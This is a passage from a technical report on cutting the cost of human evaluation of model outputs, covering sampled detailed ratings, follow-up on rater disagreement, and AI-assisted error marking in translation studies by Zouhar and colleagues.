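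This calculation depends on raters using the reference they are given, which they may not do when the document is long and they have little time. It also applies to system averages, whereas preference data for training consist of individual labels, and collecting more labels does not correct the wrong ones. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, the model trained on marked errors made fewer factual mistakes than the one trained on preferences, even though the marks covered a quarter as many answers.

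### Detailed ratings for a random sample

A team that can't afford to check everything can give all outputs a cheap rating and a random sample of them a detailed one. The cheap ratings then help to correct for any accidental differences between the sample and the rest. If *N* outputs have a cheap rating, *n* of them also have a detailed one, and the two ratings correlate at ρ, the variance of the estimated average is approximately

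σ² · [(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N]

With 1,000 cheap ratings, 250 detailed ones and a correlation of 0.9 between the two, the estimate is about as precise as one from 637 detailed ratings. At a correlation of 0.5, the equivalent number falls to 308, and at zero the cheap ratings add no precision.

The correlation is likely to be low where fidelity most needs checking. Across the systems in the URGENT 2025 results, the correlation between listeners' quality scores and phone similarity was 0.08. If the same were true of individual outputs, a team could learn about fidelity only from the detailed sample, though that would be enough to compare systems if the sample was large and random.

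Kamalloo and colleagues checked support for 754 of the training answers (24%) and found that 73% of those were fully supported. If they had chosen the answers at random, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points, which is good enough for judging the model. But the other 2,460 answers have no support label, so a reward model can't learn about support from them.

### Detailed ratings for difficult cases

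Another way to save money is to collect extra ratings only when the first annotators disagree. In *EvalMuse-40K* (2024), a set of human ratings of generated images, three annotators first graded how well each image matched its prompt. If their grades differed by two points or more, further annotators rated the image, so each image received three to six ratings.

The same principle could apply to preference labels. Raters would choose between two outputs and give separate scores only if the choice was close. If an overall choice costs 1 unit and detailed scoring costs 2, following up on 30% of pairs brings the average total to 1.6 units per pair. If more than half of the pairs need a follow-up, scoring every pair in detail from the start is cheaper.

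This design has a serious weakness for fidelity. If listeners compare a muffled "nine" with a crisp "five" without hearing the original, they may all prefer the crisp version. The choice may then not look close, and the pair would never reach the detailed stage. EvalMuse-40K's rule has a similar limit, since annotators who all overlook the same fault will agree with one another.

Testers can reduce the risk by also choosing some clear wins at random for detailed rating and giving them more weight in the averages. For example, if testers rate every close pair in detail but only one in ten clear wins, each clear win in the sample should count ten times. Otherwise the averages would mainly reflect the close pairs.

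### Letting software mark the errors first

Zouhar and colleagues tested whether people could correct a model's error marks instead of marking all the errors themselves. GEMBA, a tool that prompts GPT-4, marked errors in the English-to-German translations that Kocmi and colleagues had used to test ESA. Professional translators then deleted, changed or added marks and gave each segment an overall score.

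Raters saved only about 10% of their time per segment, close to the 12% and 2% that Riley and colleagues found for MQM. This fits the idea that raters spend most of their time reading, since they still have to read the translation to check the marks. Zouhar and colleagues emphasise that the time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds, but this is mainly because the software supplied so many marks that segments ended up with 1.63 on average instead of 0.45.

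Rating fewer segments could save more. GEMBA found no errors in about 24% of segments, and the translators marked none in nearly nine out of ten of those. Leaving out the segments where GEMBA found no errors would have changed the order of only one pair of systems. Skipping them is therefore worthwhile for comparing systems, but it is riskier for finding mistakes in meaning, because no person would see a fluent error that GEMBA missed.

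Assisted raters also gave more stable rankings. Zouhar and colleagues estimate that 2,000 assisted annotations give rankings as stable as 2,500 ordinary ones. They measured stability by checking how often a small subset of the ratings put two systems in the same order as the full set. With 40 segments, the orders matched 92.4% of the time for assisted raters, 90.3% for ordinary ESA raters, and 93.1% for GEMBA alone. GEMBA's high figure illustrates the problem with this measure, since a rater that makes the same mistakes every time will also be very consistent.

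### Do raters follow the model?

Zouhar and colleagues tested their raters' attention by replacing part of some translations with nonsense that the software had left unmarked. In one example, a sentence about postponing a meeting ended in "squirrels are never". Assisted raters marked 71% of these passages, compared with 56% for raters who worked from scratch, so the existing marks didn't stop them from looking for other errors. However, the assisted raters' scores were less sensitive to the damage. They scored the damaged version below the original 76% of the time, compared with 86% for the unassisted raters.

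Nonsense is also easier to spot than a wrong hour in a smooth sentence. In the test by Riley and colleagues, raters left up to a quarter of the planted false marks unchanged. A team that uses error marks from software could plant both unmarked errors and false marks in its own material, and retrain or replace raters who often miss them.

The model can also favour translations from related models. GEMBA, which runs on GPT-4, and the assisted raters both ranked a GPT-4 translation system first. That system may have deserved to rank first, but a model that misinterprets a sentence when translating it may well repeat the mistake when checking the result. Zouhar and colleagues suggest using two different models to supply the marks. They also advise against using assisted ratings to test automatic metrics, because the ratings would favour the metric that helped produce them.
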